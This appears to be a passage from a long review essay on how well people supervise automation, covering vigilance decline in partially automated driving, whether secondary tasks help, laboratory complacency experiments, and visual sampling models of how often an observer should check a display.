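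Other researchers, including Thomson and colleagues, suggest that the total amount of attention stays constant during a watch, but more of it goes to the observer's own thoughts. In their view, the mind wanders by default, and the observer's ability to keep it on the task weakens over time. A related theory holds that people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against that of whatever else they could be doing. If that is right, a phone within reach may make watching harder even before the driver picks it up.

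These theories lead to different predictions about a secondary task. If watching exhausts people, their performance should decline faster with a second task. If it bores them, the extra task should help. If their minds wander anyway, a light task might do little harm.

The evidence does not consistently favour one theory. In one experiment described by Hemmerich and colleagues, people's performance declined markedly when the mental load was low or high, but not when it was intermediate. This would reconcile the boredom and exhaustion explanations, but another experiment did not reproduce the pattern. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to act together, to different degrees in different jobs.

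Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a pointless watch on someone with no reason to care about it. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study that found no decline in sensitivity among people reading mammograms, for whom a miss could mean an undetected cancer. Researchers therefore need to use a driving task to test whether the decline also occurs when people supervise a car.

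### Drivers watching for hazards

In a 2018 driving simulator experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants in a partially automated car watched for hazards that the automation would not detect. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also reported a high workload and considerable stress.

The same researchers ran a larger experiment to test whether exhaustion or boredom was responsible. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students, handed over their phones and watches and took a 40-minute simulated drive. The car steered itself along a straight road in fog at 60 mph and passed other cars waiting at junctions. Most had stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel for each one that did. Because of the fog, each car was visible for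 only about a third of a second.

In an experiment by Greenlee and his colleagues, half the drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds and the other half passed one every four seconds. The cars alternated predictably between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. On the fast schedule a driver judged 1,200 cars during the drive, of which 64 were dangerous.

Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars over time, with nearly all of the decline between the first ten minutes and the second. They also detected fewer when the cars came faster and when their side was random. Detections fell by 20% from the first ten minutes to the last in the hardest combination, and by 6% in the easiest. The researchers concluded that drivers were overloaded.

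The results support that conclusion less firmly than the researchers suggest. More frequent and less predictable cars made the task harder from the beginning, as nearly any theory would predict. The theory of exhausted resources also predicts a steeper decline when demands are higher. The average decline was steeper, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only fifteen drivers in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

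The researchers also relied on a fall in sensitivity, measured by a statistic called $A'$. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which $A'$ falls when observers become more reluctant to respond, even if their true sensitivity stays the same. The drivers did become more reluctant, perhaps partly because dangerous cars had been almost twice as common in the practice drive. Some of the fall in $A'$ may therefore reflect this reluctance rather than a real loss of sensitivity.

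Whatever the cause, drivers with no phone and only one task got worse at it within twenty minutes. They also couldn't easily tell how badly they were doing. Drivers in the harder conditions detected fewer dangerous cars but did not rate the work as more demanding than other drivers did. If real drivers are equally unaware, they can't be relied on to stop supervising when they are no longer fit to do it.

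The experiment does not show how quickly a real driver's attention would decline. Judging thirty cars a minute in fog is much busier than supervising a car on a quiet motorway, and 64 hazards in 40 minutes is far more than any driver should meet. A real driver has fewer tiring judgements to make, but the drive is also duller, so boredom could matter more than it did in the simulator.

### A change within five minutes

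Fatigue cannot fully explain poor monitoring, because attention seems to fall almost as soon as the automation takes over. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had twenty people complete six simulated drives of about five minutes each, three manual and three partially automated. During every drive, the participants heard a tone each second and pressed a button when it was high rather than low. A fifth of the tones were high.

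The researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to the high tones, focusing on the P3, a positive wave that peaks roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after an event. Psychologists treat its size as a sign of how much attention a person gives to interpreting the event. In earlier research with other tasks, making the main task easier usually increased the P3 for a secondary task, as if the person had more attention to spare.

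Here the P3 became smaller. Participants rated automated driving as less demanding, but they seemed to give less attention to the tones as well. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that people may put in less effort when less is required, or that their capacity for attention may shrink when they have too little to do, as Young and Stanton have proposed.

The participants rated themselves no sleepier when the car was automated, so drowsiness probably did not cause the difference. They did grow sleepier over the session, and the P3 shrank further, whether or not the car was automated. Automation and time on the task therefore seem to reduce attention separately.

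The smaller brain response had no visible effect on performance. Participants still answered more than 98% of the tones correctly, about as quickly as when driving by hand. The researchers did not stage an automation failure, so they could not tell whether people with a smaller P3 would have been slower to take over. The tones were themselves a secondary task, and attention fell anyway, which is slight evidence against the idea that a secondary task keeps supervisors attentive. But pressing a button for a tone is not very engaging, and a conversation might have kept participants more attentive.

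### When the supervisor's mind wanders

Casner and Schooler's pilots may have let their thoughts wander because people stop paying attention when they trust the automation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether more reliable automation makes the mind wander more in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*.

Sixteen employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles in two sessions of about 50 minutes, held on separate days. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 5 of 67 groups of obstacles in one session and at 27 in the other. Participants had to click a button to prevent each collision. About every two minutes, they also answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

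In the first ten minutes, about 30% of the answers described thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or a recent meal, and in the last ten minutes 47% did. About another third of the answers in each period described thoughts related to the task, such as how well the participant was doing. Participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more, as expected, but their minds did not wander to unrelated matters more often when they were supervising it.

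Making automation less reliable, or reminding people that it can fail, might therefore do little to stop their minds wandering. But the participants were novices who had used each autopilot for less than an hour, so trust might still matter after months of use. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

During unrelated thoughts, participants had smaller pupils, blinked more often and rated the task as less demanding than when they were focused. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a partial disconnection from the screen. Such a disconnection could make a supervisor miss a failure, but their experiment doesn't show that it did. Participants corrected about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors in both sessions, helped by an orange circle that marked an obstacle when the drone came too close. The researchers had not designed the experiment to measure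 how mind wandering affects performance, and too few questions came just after an error to reveal an effect. Evidence for an effect comes from other tasks. In their earlier review, Gouraud and colleagues note that Casner and Schooler's pilots were more likely to forget a required position report when their minds had wandered.

### The case for talking to stay alert

A second task might keep the supervisor awake, and falling asleep would harm monitoring more than any conversation. Long-distance drivers who turn on the radio or phone a friend seem to do so for this reason.

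Atchley and Chan (2011) tested whether a second task helps or harms drivers on a monotonous drive in a simulator. Some participants only drove, some also did a verbal task throughout, and some did one only late in the drive. When vigilance was at its lowest, those doing a verbal task kept their lane better and steered with more control. Chan and Atchley used a longer drive in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task when Feeling Fatigued* (2011), and again found better driving with a well-timed verbal task when fatigue was greatest.

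Atchley, Chan and Gregersen (2014), in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, compared four secondary tasks during a tiring 90-minute drive and looked for signs of alertness in brain recordings. When people did a verbal task, both their alertness and their driving improved. Together, these experiments make a reasonable case that talking can make tired drivers more alert, rather than merely changing how they steer.

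They also suggest that timing matters. A conversation that helps an exhausted driver in the second hour may only distract a fresh one in the first ten minutes. Chan's thesis, *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*, which includes laboratory and simulator experiments, found that secondary tasks interfered strongly with watching, although people who did both tasks throughout improved in some respects. Another simulator study of monotonous driving found that conversation did more harm than good.

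These benefits may not carry over to partial automation, because the experiments on verbal tasks measured how well people drove by hand. A conversation that steadies the driver's steering improves a job that a partially automated car does itself. Better lane-keeping is also a poor sign that a driver will notice hazards. Several researchers have found that people weave less while talking, but Strayer and Johnson found in 2001 that people doing a steering-like tracking task missed more signals and responded more slowly when they were on a mobile phone.

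### Staying awake and watching the road

Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish between alertness, a general readiness to respond, and vigilance, which a person directs at something in particular. Vigilance requires alertness, since no one can watch the road while asleep, but a driver absorbed in an argument on the phone may be wide awake and still pay no attention to the road. A secondary task can therefore make people more alert but worse at supervising.

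A single laboratory session can measure two related abilities. In one test, a countdown appears now and then and the person stops it by pressing any key, which requires little more than being ready. In the other, the person has to notice when an arrow is slightly out of line and respond differently from usual, which requires a decision about what they have seen. Hemmerich and colleagues report that caffeine and exercise affect the two abilities differently. A drowsy driver who becomes quicker at stopping a countdown may therefore not have become better at spotting a stopped car ahead.

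The most direct test of a secondary task during partial automation is *Boring But Demanding*, a simulator study in which drivers had to monitor the road. The researchers set out two opposing predictions, that a secondary task would worsen the vigilance decrement by using up attention or reduce it by keeping drivers engaged. In the accepted manuscript, they concluded that a secondary task may help alleviate the decrement. This is stronger evidence against the idea that secondary tasks always harm supervision than the lane-keeping experiments provide, because Level 2 drivers have to watch the road.

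A smaller decrement doesn't guarantee that the driver catches more hazards. For example, a driver with nothing else to do might catch 90% of hazards at the start of a 40-minute drive and decline steadily to 70% by the end, while a driver on a call catches 80% throughout. The call removes the decrement, but both drivers catch the same number of hazards overall, and the one on the call does worse for the first twenty minutes. If the driver on the call caught only 75%, the call would reduce the number of hazards caught over the whole drive, although it would still help in the last ten minutes. To decide whether a secondary task helps, one has to compare detection rates at each stage of the drive as well as how much they decline.

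The kind of second task probably matters as well. Caggiano and Parasuraman asked people to remember either spatial or verbal material while they watched for a spatial signal. Performance declined over time when people were remembering spatial material, but not when they were remembering verbal material. Wickens's theory would predict this, since two spatial tasks share more resources than a spatial task and a verbal one. Hemmerich and colleagues mention other experiments that found no such effect of memory load, so the pattern is uncertain. Still, it gives some reason to prefer talking as a second task over anything that involves picturing a place or a route.

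The case for a secondary task is much stronger at Level 3, where the driver mainly has to be awake enough to respond to a takeover request. An activity that keeps the driver awake serves that purpose even if it takes all of their attention, as long as they notice the request and can put the activity aside in time. At Level 2 there may be no request, so a driver who is awake but absorbed in something else could miss an automation failure.

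A secondary task is most likely to help a Level 2 driver late in a long, monotonous drive, if the task is spoken and easy to drop. Drivers who feel tired could also stop and rest, which would restore some of their attention without dividing it. The research on verbal tasks does not support reading messages or watching videos, which take the driver's eyes off the road.

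## Experiments on monitoring automation while doing other tasks

Laboratory experiments from 1989 to 2007 are the main basis for the claim that people doing other tasks neglect reliable automation rather than those tasks. Most of the experiments used simple simulations of flying or air traffic control.

Researchers call this neglect automation complacency, which means monitoring automation less than some standard requires and so missing failures or noticing them late. The word came from aviation. Parasuraman and colleagues quote NASA's manual for coding incident reports, which defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" when someone assumes without good reason that all is well. Self-satisfaction is hard to measure, and later definitions mostly leave it out. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that these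 definitions generally agree that people are complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than they should and performance suffers as a result.

A standard for how often it is sensible to check a system matters because even someone who meets it will miss some failures. Most of the experiments recorded only how many failures people missed and treated a high number as a sign of poor monitoring. Merritt and colleagues mention the objection that this is circular because it uses the supposed result of complacency as proof of complacency.

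### When watching is the only job

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had forty students supervise automation with no other task to do. The students watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a small block of text showed each aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could notice only by comparing the numbers.

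Half the students had a computer aid that announced when two aircraft had matching altitudes, and the other half had to find every matching pair themselves. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it would miss a few pairs and that they were its backup. It missed two, one about fifteen minutes into the session and one near the end, and both times the aircraft were heading towards each other.

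Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to rely on it more and more, and to do worse by the end than students without it. But students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed, and the unaided students detected 36 of them. The aid slowed students down at first. Those who had it took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the earlier conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for the others. For the later conflict, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

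That slow first response may matter more than it seems, even though the totals were similar. Before the aid's first miss, students knew it could fail only because the researchers had told them, but afterwards they might have seen it happen. Many drivers will likewise not have seen their car's automation fail before it meets something it cannot handle. Response times to the first miss also varied much more among students with the aid (a standard deviation of 19 seconds, compared with about 7 without it), so some responses were much slower than the average.

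Two features of the experiment also made events easier to catch. Students with the aid still had to find the Xs themselves, in the same blocks of text that showed the altitudes, so they had a reason to keep looking at every aircraft. Each event also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who took a minute to notice it still scored a hit. Thackray and Touchstone thought complacency might not be a serious problem over short periods, but cautioned that their results could not show what would happen with automation that almost never fails.

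### Adding two more tasks

The experiments that most researchers cite as evidence of complacency gave people more to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested forty people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. In the first, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel tanks by hand, as the eight students tested by Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy had done. But for the third task, an automated system watched four engine gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to supervise the system.

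A technical report that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1992 describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position. What followed depended on the automation:

1. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. The participant had nothing to do.
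2. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge.
3. If the participant had not responded within ten seconds, the pointer returned to normal anyway and the computer recorded a miss.

The 24 participants worked for four half-hour sessions. Twelve had automation with constant reliability. For six of them it always detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the other six it always detected 9 (56.25%). The remaining twelve participants had automation with variable reliability, which alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

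In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that participants whose automation had constant reliability caught an average of 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. This is consistent with the 1992 report, in which the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% after the first forty minutes, while the constant-reliability group continued to catch few. The difference was clear after about twenty minutes, and the group that caught more failures was no slower to respond.

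For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without changing anything else on the screen, so people had to catch every malfunction themselves. Those who were used to constant reliability improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

In the second experiment, people supervised the automated gauges without also having to do the joystick and fuel tank tasks. They caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The difference between the two experiments is the main evidence that doing other tasks causes people to monitor automation poorly.

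A heavy workload is not enough to explain it either. Before the first experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and both groups detected malfunctions at a similar, high rate. The eight students, who had no automation, also caught most malfunctions with either of the other tasks added. Put together, the results look like this:

| | Only watching the gauges | Also tracking and managing fuel |
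|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nearly all malfunctions caught | High rate of detection |
| Automation with constant reliability | Nearly all failures caught | About a third of failures caught |

People did badly only when they had both other tasks and automation that could run without their help. This is roughly what we would expect if they took attention from the automation rather than from the other tasks. However, the table combines different groups of people, and those with automation had only two or seven malfunctions to catch every ten minutes, compared with sixteen for those without it. People tend to become more reluctant to report events when they are rarer.

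The length of time that a failure stays visible also matters when comparing these experiments with the radar study. Suppose someone looks at a gauge every $T$ seconds and always notices a failure if it is there. If each failure lasts $L$ seconds and begins at a random moment, the chance of catching it is

$$p = \min(1,\; L/T)$$

A person who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the failures that lasted 10 seconds, but every failure that lasted 90 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone's students might therefore have missed many more conflicts if the conflicts had disappeared after 10 seconds. This is a reason to put more weight on the experiment with the gauges alone than on the contrast between the two laboratories.

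### Constant reliability or high reliability

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted that people would monitor automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view of a device that people form when they first meet it and that strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. Someone whose automation always performs at the same level decides early how much checking it needs, while someone whose automation varies has to keep revising that decision.

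Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between participants with constant 56.25% reliability, who had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, and those with constant 87.5% reliability, who had two. They called this somewhat surprising. If the simpler explanation were right, and people check more when they have recently seen more failures, the first group should have done much better, so this result is the best evidence that constancy itself matters.

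Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the experiment with 24 new participants. People whose automation had constant high reliability again caught the fewest failures, but this time those with constant low reliability did about as well as those with variable reliability, as the simpler explanation would predict. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they could not obtain all the details. Each laboratory tested only six people with constant low reliability, so the disagreement could also be due to chance.

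Two other experiments confirmed that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies, but could not show why. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, and Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, compared automation that stayed 87.5% reliable with automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. People with variable automation had an average of four and a half failures to catch every ten minutes, while people with constant automation had two. The first group could have done better because the reliability kept changing or because the automation failed more often, and neither experiment included a group with constant low reliability to separate these explanations.

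Bagheri and Jamieson ruled out one version of the simpler explanation by looking only at the ten-minute periods when the variable automation was at 87.5%, so that everyone had two failures to catch. People with variable reliability still did better. However, they had usually had seven failures in the previous ten minutes, and it would be reasonable for them to keep checking closely for a while.

Other studies are more consistent on the effect of high reliability. Merritt and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by May and others in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even at low reliability, they did worse than people doing the job by hand. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. People were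 worse at monitoring the more reliable systems, and those who trusted a system more tended to monitor it less effectively.

More reliable automation can improve the combined performance of person and machine even if the person supervises it less well. In the 1993 experiment, automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% left 12.5% of malfunctions to the supervisor. If the supervisor caught a third of those, together they dealt with about 92% of malfunctions. The variable automation had an average reliability of about 72%, and a supervisor who caught 82% of the remaining malfunctions would bring the total to about 95%. But automation with a constant reliability of 93% would exceed that total even if its supervisor still caught only a third of its failures.

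That calculation probably overstates how well the very reliable automation would do, since supervisors may catch less than a third of failures when failures are rarer. Still, deliberately making automation worse to keep people alert would usually do more harm than good. The results give some reason to interrupt long periods of uneventful supervision, for example by returning control to the person at intervals.

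### Where people look

Bagheri and Jamieson also recorded eye movements and calculated how long participants went between looks at the gauges, which let them measure monitoring separately from misses. The gaps were longest for participants whose automation had constant high reliability. Longer gaps were associated with fewer detected failures (a correlation of −0.57), as one would expect when failures disappear after ten seconds.

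Despite this, Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that these participants were complacent. People who become complacent after long experience of reliable automation should look less over time, but the gaps between these participants' looks grew during the first half hour and then shrank. People with constant high reliability also did not report trusting the automation more than others did. They had the least confidence in their own ability to monitor it, and the researchers suggest that they may have begun looking more often because they thought they were missing things.

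These are good reasons to doubt that the participants had become comfortable relying on the automation, but weaker reasons to doubt that they checked it too seldom, because a person who starts checking more often may still not check enough. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that firmer conclusions would need a comparison with the best possible rate of checking. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because the researchers calculated that with six people in each group they had only a 30% chance of detecting a difference in trust. Across all participants, however, those who trusted the automation more tended to look at the gauges less often and catch fewer failures.

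A busy person may neglect automation without trusting it very much. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check automated systems in imagined busy situations. Their answers were related to their attitudes towards monitoring under pressure, but not significantly to their general tendency to trust machines. What people say they would do is only weak evidence of what they actually do, but the result is consistent with the idea that people neglect automation more because of their other work than because they trust the machine.

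In a 1997 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss automation failures only because the gauges are off to one side. They put the automated gauges in the centre of the screen, where the twelve participants were already looking to do their joystick task. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly, while those whose automation had variable reliability did not.

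Twelve people are too few to show that the position of a display makes no difference, but the result suggests that moving a display closer to someone's line of sight is not enough to make them monitor it. Merritt and colleagues cite another attempt in which centring the display also failed to solve the problem.

Other eye-tracking studies suggest that people can miss automation failures either because they look too little or because they look without noticing. Merritt and colleagues summarise several studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task. But in Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study, some air traffic controllers looked at a conflict between aircraft and still missed it. This resembles inattentional blindness, except that finding conflicts is a central part of a controller's job.

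### Whether the other tasks get the attention

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency arises when people with too much to do actively shift their attention to the tasks they have to perform by hand and check the automation less. On this account, complacency reflects how people divide their attention rather than laziness. They noted that dividing attention this way could even be sensible when the automation is reliable.

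An experiment on tasks that switched between manual and automatic control supports this. Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 young adults the same three tasks and, for most participants, automated one task for ten minutes at a time. People responded faster to malfunctions on the gauges when the computer handled the joystick or fuel task, and they kept the joystick target better centred when it handled the fuel or gauge task. So at least some of the attention that automation freed seems to have gone to the remaining manual tasks.

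Participants also noticed only some of the small errors the researchers had built into the automation. They reported half of the errors in the joystick task, 40% of those on the gauges and a quarter of those in the fuel task. The researchers had discouraged them from searching for these errors, so the figures are only a rough guide to how closely people supervise.

The complacency experiments provide less support for the idea that people shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick and fuel tasks. If people using automation with constant high reliability did this, they should do better at those tasks than people who keep checking the gauges. Bagheri and Jamieson found no significant difference between their groups on either task, and Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found no sign of a trade-off. In the 2007 experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability managed their fuel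 no better than the others.

One possible reason is that checking the gauges takes little time, so skipping it improves the other tasks too little to show up in small groups. Another is that extra attention may not help someone who is already keeping the target centred about as well as they can. Some of the missing attention may also have gone to unrelated thoughts, as it did for many of the people supervising the drone autopilot. The experiments show that people neglect automation when they have other work to do, but do not show very precisely what they do with the attention they save.

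The results are also harder to interpret because participants who put the manual tasks first were partly doing what the experimenter had asked. In the 1992 report, the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, although they still had to supervise the automation and correct its failures. Participants in the 2007 experiment received similar instructions.

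The instructions probably don't fully explain the poor detection. In the original experiment, participants whose automation varied in reliability received the same instructions and still caught most failures. Bagheri and Jamieson treated all three tasks as equally important, and participants whose automation had constant high reliability still did worst. But the instructions probably lowered detection in the experiments that used them, so a figure such as 33% probably understates how many failures a busy person would normally catch.

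Singh, Singh and Saha found that people monitoring automation with variable reliability caught more failures, but also raised more false alarms, than people monitoring automation with constant reliability. This suggests that the constant-reliability group missed more failures because they wanted more evidence before reacting or spent less time looking for it, rather than because they became worse at telling a faulty gauge from a normal one. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-movement results favour the explanation that they spent less time looking.

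### Practice and professional experience

Singh, Singh and Saha tested whether more practice with automation would make people better supervisors. Eighty non-pilots trained for either 30 or 60 minutes, then did two half-hour sessions with the same three tasks. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught 41% of failures on average, and those whose automation varied in reliability caught 59%. The extra half hour of training did not significantly change the share of failures either group caught, although it did help people respond faster and manage the fuel better.

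The 2007 experiment was larger than the others and found the same kind of effect, but the difference was 18 percentage points, compared with 49 in 1993. The original experiment may have exaggerated the effect, as small experiments often do. In 2007, people using automation with variable reliability also did much worse than those in 1993. Detection rates varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of around 35 percentage points. Even when the automation's reliability was constant, some people supervised it well while others missed nearly everything.

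Half an hour is also a short time to learn to supervise. Practice usually helps when people can see their mistakes, but when Bagheri and Jamieson's participants missed a failure, the pointer went back to normal and they never learned of it. Even months of practice under those conditions might give someone little reason to change how often they looked.

Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman tested fully qualified air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked, but when it missed a particular conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than when they had no aid. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts and novices are both prone to complacency and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

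The evidence supports a narrower version of that conclusion. When people start using a new aid, neither years of experience in the job nor an hour of practice with the aid reliably keeps them from missing its failures. These results do not show how well people would monitor the same automation after practising with it for a long time and being accurately told about every failure they missed.

### Failures that hardly ever happen

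Even at 87.5% reliability, the gauges' automation failed about once every five minutes. People may supervise automation that fails this often very differently from automation that works for months on end.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people in sessions with only one failure. Those who also had to manage the joystick and fuel were less likely to notice it than those who only supervised the gauges, so the problem does not depend on frequent failures. It is also harder to attribute the misses to people having learned how many failures to expect, since each session had only one.

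People were less likely to notice a failure late in a session, even when they only had to keep watch and had no other task. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be the ordinary vigilance decrement, which would happen without any automation to rely on. Comparing people with and without secondary tasks gives better evidence of the tasks' effect than measuring decline over time among people who have them.

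Even one failure an hour is far more than most drivers will encounter, so the laboratory results are more likely to understate than overstate the effect of rarity. Thackray and Touchstone also thought their students took the work seriously because they saw themselves as the backup for an unreliable aid. A driver whose car's automation has never failed has less reason to think a backup is needed.

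The imposed tasks may make the effect seem larger than it would be on the road, because drivers can often put their own tasks aside. Mistakes in monitoring the gauges also had no consequences beyond the experiment, whereas fear of a crash might make a driver look up more often. Most participants were students or other volunteers who had used the simulation for a few hours at most.

No experiment has measured these differences against each other, so whether they cancel out is a guess. For drivers, the most direct test would be to compare the same person supervising the same car with and without another task, over months rather than hours, with a camera recording their eyes.

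## When looking away from reliable automation is reasonable

A person with too much to do may be right to check reliable automation only occasionally. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the complacency experiments in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. Most of those experiments counted missed failures, but even a person who looks in the best possible pattern will miss some failures that begin and end while they are looking elsewhere. On this argument, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

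Moray called people "complacent" if they look less often than the ideal observer, "sceptical" if they look more often, and "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered, if they look as often as the ideal observer. Scepticism is also a fault, because needless checking takes time from other tasks. Moray and Inagaki thought the charge of complacency was often unfair, writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). A designer who gives someone three tasks and makes a fault visible for only ten seconds has made some misses likely, whatever the person's attitude.

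In the 1993 three-task experiment, people with constant automation could still have caught many more failures, since people with variable automation did so on the same display. Whether closer monitoring would have been worthwhile is harder to say, and depends on how often people need to look at a source.

### How often a source needs a look

The psychologist John Senders worked on this question from the 1950s. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) point out in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* that people cannot look at widely separated sources at once, so they must sample them in turn. Senders proposed that people need to look at each source as often as it changes.

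He took the exact rule from communication engineering. The bandwidth of a signal is the highest frequency it contains, measured in cycles per second (Hz). According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, anyone who wants to reconstruct a signal from separate readings needs at least two readings for every cycle of that highest frequency. For a source with bandwidth $B$, the number of looks per second must be

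$$f \ge 2B$$

A pointer that never swings faster than once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz and needs a look every five seconds.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks at a dial rose with its bandwidth in almost a straight line, with a slope of 2.44, a little steeper than the theory requires. But when five other people watched six dials, including two very slow ones, the line was much flatter:

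$$f = 0.18 + 0.61B$$

On this line, people looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about every 5 seconds, although once every 17 seconds would have been enough. They looked at the fastest dial (0.48 Hz) only once every two seconds, although it needed about one look a second. Senders thought people might forget what a slow dial had shown and go back to check. He noted that someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, but this doesn't explain why the two experiments gave such different slopes.

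Eisma and his colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker and got nearly the same line, even though the students had only 20 seconds of practice. The students pressed the key in time for only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, despite looking at it far more often than the theorem requires. A supervisor usually needs to look at the right moment, and looking often enough to follow a signal evidently doesn't ensure that.

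The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was close to the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, so they were not following a fixed schedule. Senders had foreseen this. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes his three models: periodic sampling, random sampling, in which each source has its own probability of being looked at next, and conditional sampling, in which what people see in one look affects how soon they look again.

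Conditional sampling, in which the observer uses each reading to decide when to look again, works well for a gauge that drifts towards its limit, because the observer checks again sooner after a worrying reading. It works badly for automation that gives no sign of trouble until it fails, because every earlier check looks normal and gives the observer a reason to delay the next one.

Movement at the edge of vision also seems to partly guide where people look. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested 33 students who could see the dials only through a window that moved with their gaze. Without peripheral vision, the students did not distribute their attention effectively. A stationary car far ahead, or an indicator that stays green, provides little such movement.

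### Why reliable automation gets few looks

Wickens and his colleagues combined these influences in the SEEV model, which has four factors. Salience ($S$) is how much something stands out, and effort ($EF$) is how far the eyes or head must move to see it. Expectancy ($EX$) is how often the person expects something to change there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth, and value ($V$) is how much it matters to notice the change. In its usual form, the model gives the chance that someone looks at an area as

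$$P = s\,S - ef\,EF + ex\,EX + v\,V$$

where the lower-case letters are weights. The dial experiment of 2018 shows how strong effort can be. When the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, the slope relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00, but when they were at the outer edges it fell to 0.44.

When a driver reads messages while a reliable car steers itself, salience is low because a failure may look just like normal driving. Looking up takes effort, and the driver then has to find their place in the message again. After months without a failure, expectancy is close to zero. Value is the only factor that favours looking at the road, because a missed failure could kill someone. The model therefore predicts that the driver will rarely look up unless they keep that danger in mind.

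A supervisor who wants to be sure of catching a brief failure must look often, even if the automation fails only once a year. In sampling theory, the required rate of looking depends on a signal's bandwidth, which reflects how fast the signal can change, rather than on the average rate of events. If a signal stays flat all year except for one three-second spike, the supervisor would have to look every few seconds throughout the year to be sure of catching it. The rarity of failures still affects whether that much looking is worth the trouble.

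In the 1960s, Jaime Carbonell developed a model that combined the chance of a problem with the harm it would cause. Looking at one instrument delays checking the others, and the risk from each instrument grows with the time since the person last checked it. The best policy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk. An instrument that is ten times less likely to go wrong than another, but whose failure would do a hundred times as much harm, should still come first.

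### What an ideal observer would do with the gauges

A simple calculation shows how this could apply to the gauges in the complacency experiments. Suppose that each look costs one point of lost performance on the other tasks, that a missed failure costs 100 points, and that a failure stays visible for ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds catches every failure, and someone who looks every 20 seconds catches half. These are the average losses in ten minutes:

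| How often the automation fails | Never looking | A look every 20 s | A look every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times in ten minutes | 700 | 380 | 60 |
| Twice in ten minutes | 200 | 130 | 60 |
| Once an hour | 17 | 38 | 60 |

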